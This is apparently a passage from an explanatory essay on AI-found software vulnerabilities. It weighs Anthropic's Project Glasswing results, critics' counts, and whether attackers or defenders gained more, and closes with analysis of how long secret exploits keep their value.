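About one report in eight had led to a fix, and some users will not have installed it. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without outside review, so some of those reports may describe flaws that don't exist.

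Critics think even these numbers overstate the project's success. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) points out that Anthropic's own list of individual findings marked only 217 as fixed, 15 more than in September. VulnCheck, a security company, also looked at 34 published reports from a scanner that Anthropic offers to maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had decided that 19 were not security flaws, accepted six as minor, and not yet assessed the other nine.

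In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws and criticises Anthropic for withholding details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold them, because publishing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. But until it publishes the details, outsiders can't check most of its claims.

Companies that fixed their own code were much faster. In three weeks, business customers used a less capable, publicly available Anthropic model to fix more than 2,100 flaws, which was more than had been fixed with the stronger model over a longer period. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to companies being able to change the code themselves instead of going through volunteers.

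### Whether attackers or defenders gained more

Many specialists expected attackers to gain more. IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026) reports that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, warned of this in April. Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reports the reasons Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave in September. An attacker's program can detect immediately whether an attempt has worked, and a failed attempt usually does the attacker little harm. A defender often can't tell whether a precaution worked, and a bad repair can shut down the system it was meant to protect. So a person has to consider each repair and take responsibility for it.

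The Cato Institute's *Why We Shouldn’t Rush to Blame AI for All Those Recent Outages* attributes problems at several banks that November to a rapid series of security updates for flaws that AI had discovered.

Some of the evidence is better for defenders than the warnings suggest. Martin reports that software makers issued fixes at record rates over the summer, and that by late September nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. VulnCheck found that by November attackers had used only two of the 442 published flaws that it credits to Anthropic. Defenders may have fixed the flaws in time, but it may also be that most of the flaws were of little use to attackers, or that attackers had easier ways in.

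Google's counts of zero-days, which are flaws that attackers use before a fix exists, are less reassuring. NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* reports an average of 8 a month in 2025 and 11 a month in 2026, followed by a jump to 22 in August, though a single month could be a fluke.

Google's November report found that attackers still mostly rely on stolen passwords and unpatched software, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*. AI lets them do this faster and against more targets. They therefore gain less from new shortcuts than from doing familiar things well, much as AlphaZero did in chess.

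Announcing a flaw can put slow defenders in more danger, because attackers hear about it too. A large bank may install a fix the same day, while a village school with no technical staff may not hear of it for months. On 21 October, security firms disclosed serious flaws that they had used AI to help find in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites. The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks* reports that the internet company Cloudflare then saw millions of attempted attacks, though it isn't clear how many involved AI.

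AI attackers also have weaknesses that defenders can exploit. The security firm Horizon3 tested 21 models and found that they fell for decoys, such as files of fake passwords, 78.5% of the time. Human hackers did so 37% of the time. If each decoy worked independently of the others, an AI would avoid three in a row about 1% of the time and a person about 25%. In practice, an attacker who spots one decoy will probably look harder for the next, and newer models may learn to recognise them.

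Defenders probably gained where they controlled their code and could fix it quickly, and attackers probably gained against organisations that were slow to update. Nobody has shown which effect is larger. Showing this would require knowing what attackers would have done if Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April.

### How long a shortcut keeps its value

A pupil finds next week's exam paper in the school photocopier. If that one exam decides who goes to university, she needs the shortcut only once, so it doesn't matter if the teacher moves the photocopier the next day. If there is a test every week, the teacher will probably notice her marks and stop her from seeing the papers. And if the whole class finds the paper, she gains no advantage.

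The value of a shortcut therefore depends on how long it stays secret, how fast the other side can block it once they know, and whether one use is decisive. The station guard can watch a gap in the fence once she knows about it, and the organisers of Eurisko's tournament had a year to change the rules, but neither could undo an earlier escape or victory.

Saving a shortcut for later is riskier when opponents have good tools. Suppose an attacker has 20 secret ways into a company's network and wants to use one in a year. If the company has a 10% chance each month of finding and closing each one, each has a 28% chance of lasting the year (0.9¹²), and the attacker will almost certainly have at least one left. If better tools raise the monthly chance to 30%, each has a 1.4% chance of lasting, and the attacker's chance of having at least one left falls to about 24%.

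Anthropic's record offers some evidence that separate searchers find the same flaws. VulnCheck counts about 1,650 of Anthropic's findings as duplicates, and argues that the longer a flaw goes unfixed, the more likely someone else is to find it. Nearly all the duplicates appeared in the record between September and November, perhaps because Anthropic updates it in large batches, so they don't show how quickly a second discovery usually follows.

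The company's better tools won't stop an attacker who uses all 20 routes tonight. If the company can restore its systems from a backup in the morning, it loses a day's work and learns 20 things to fix. But if the attacker can do permanent damage in one night, the company will never get to use what it has learned.
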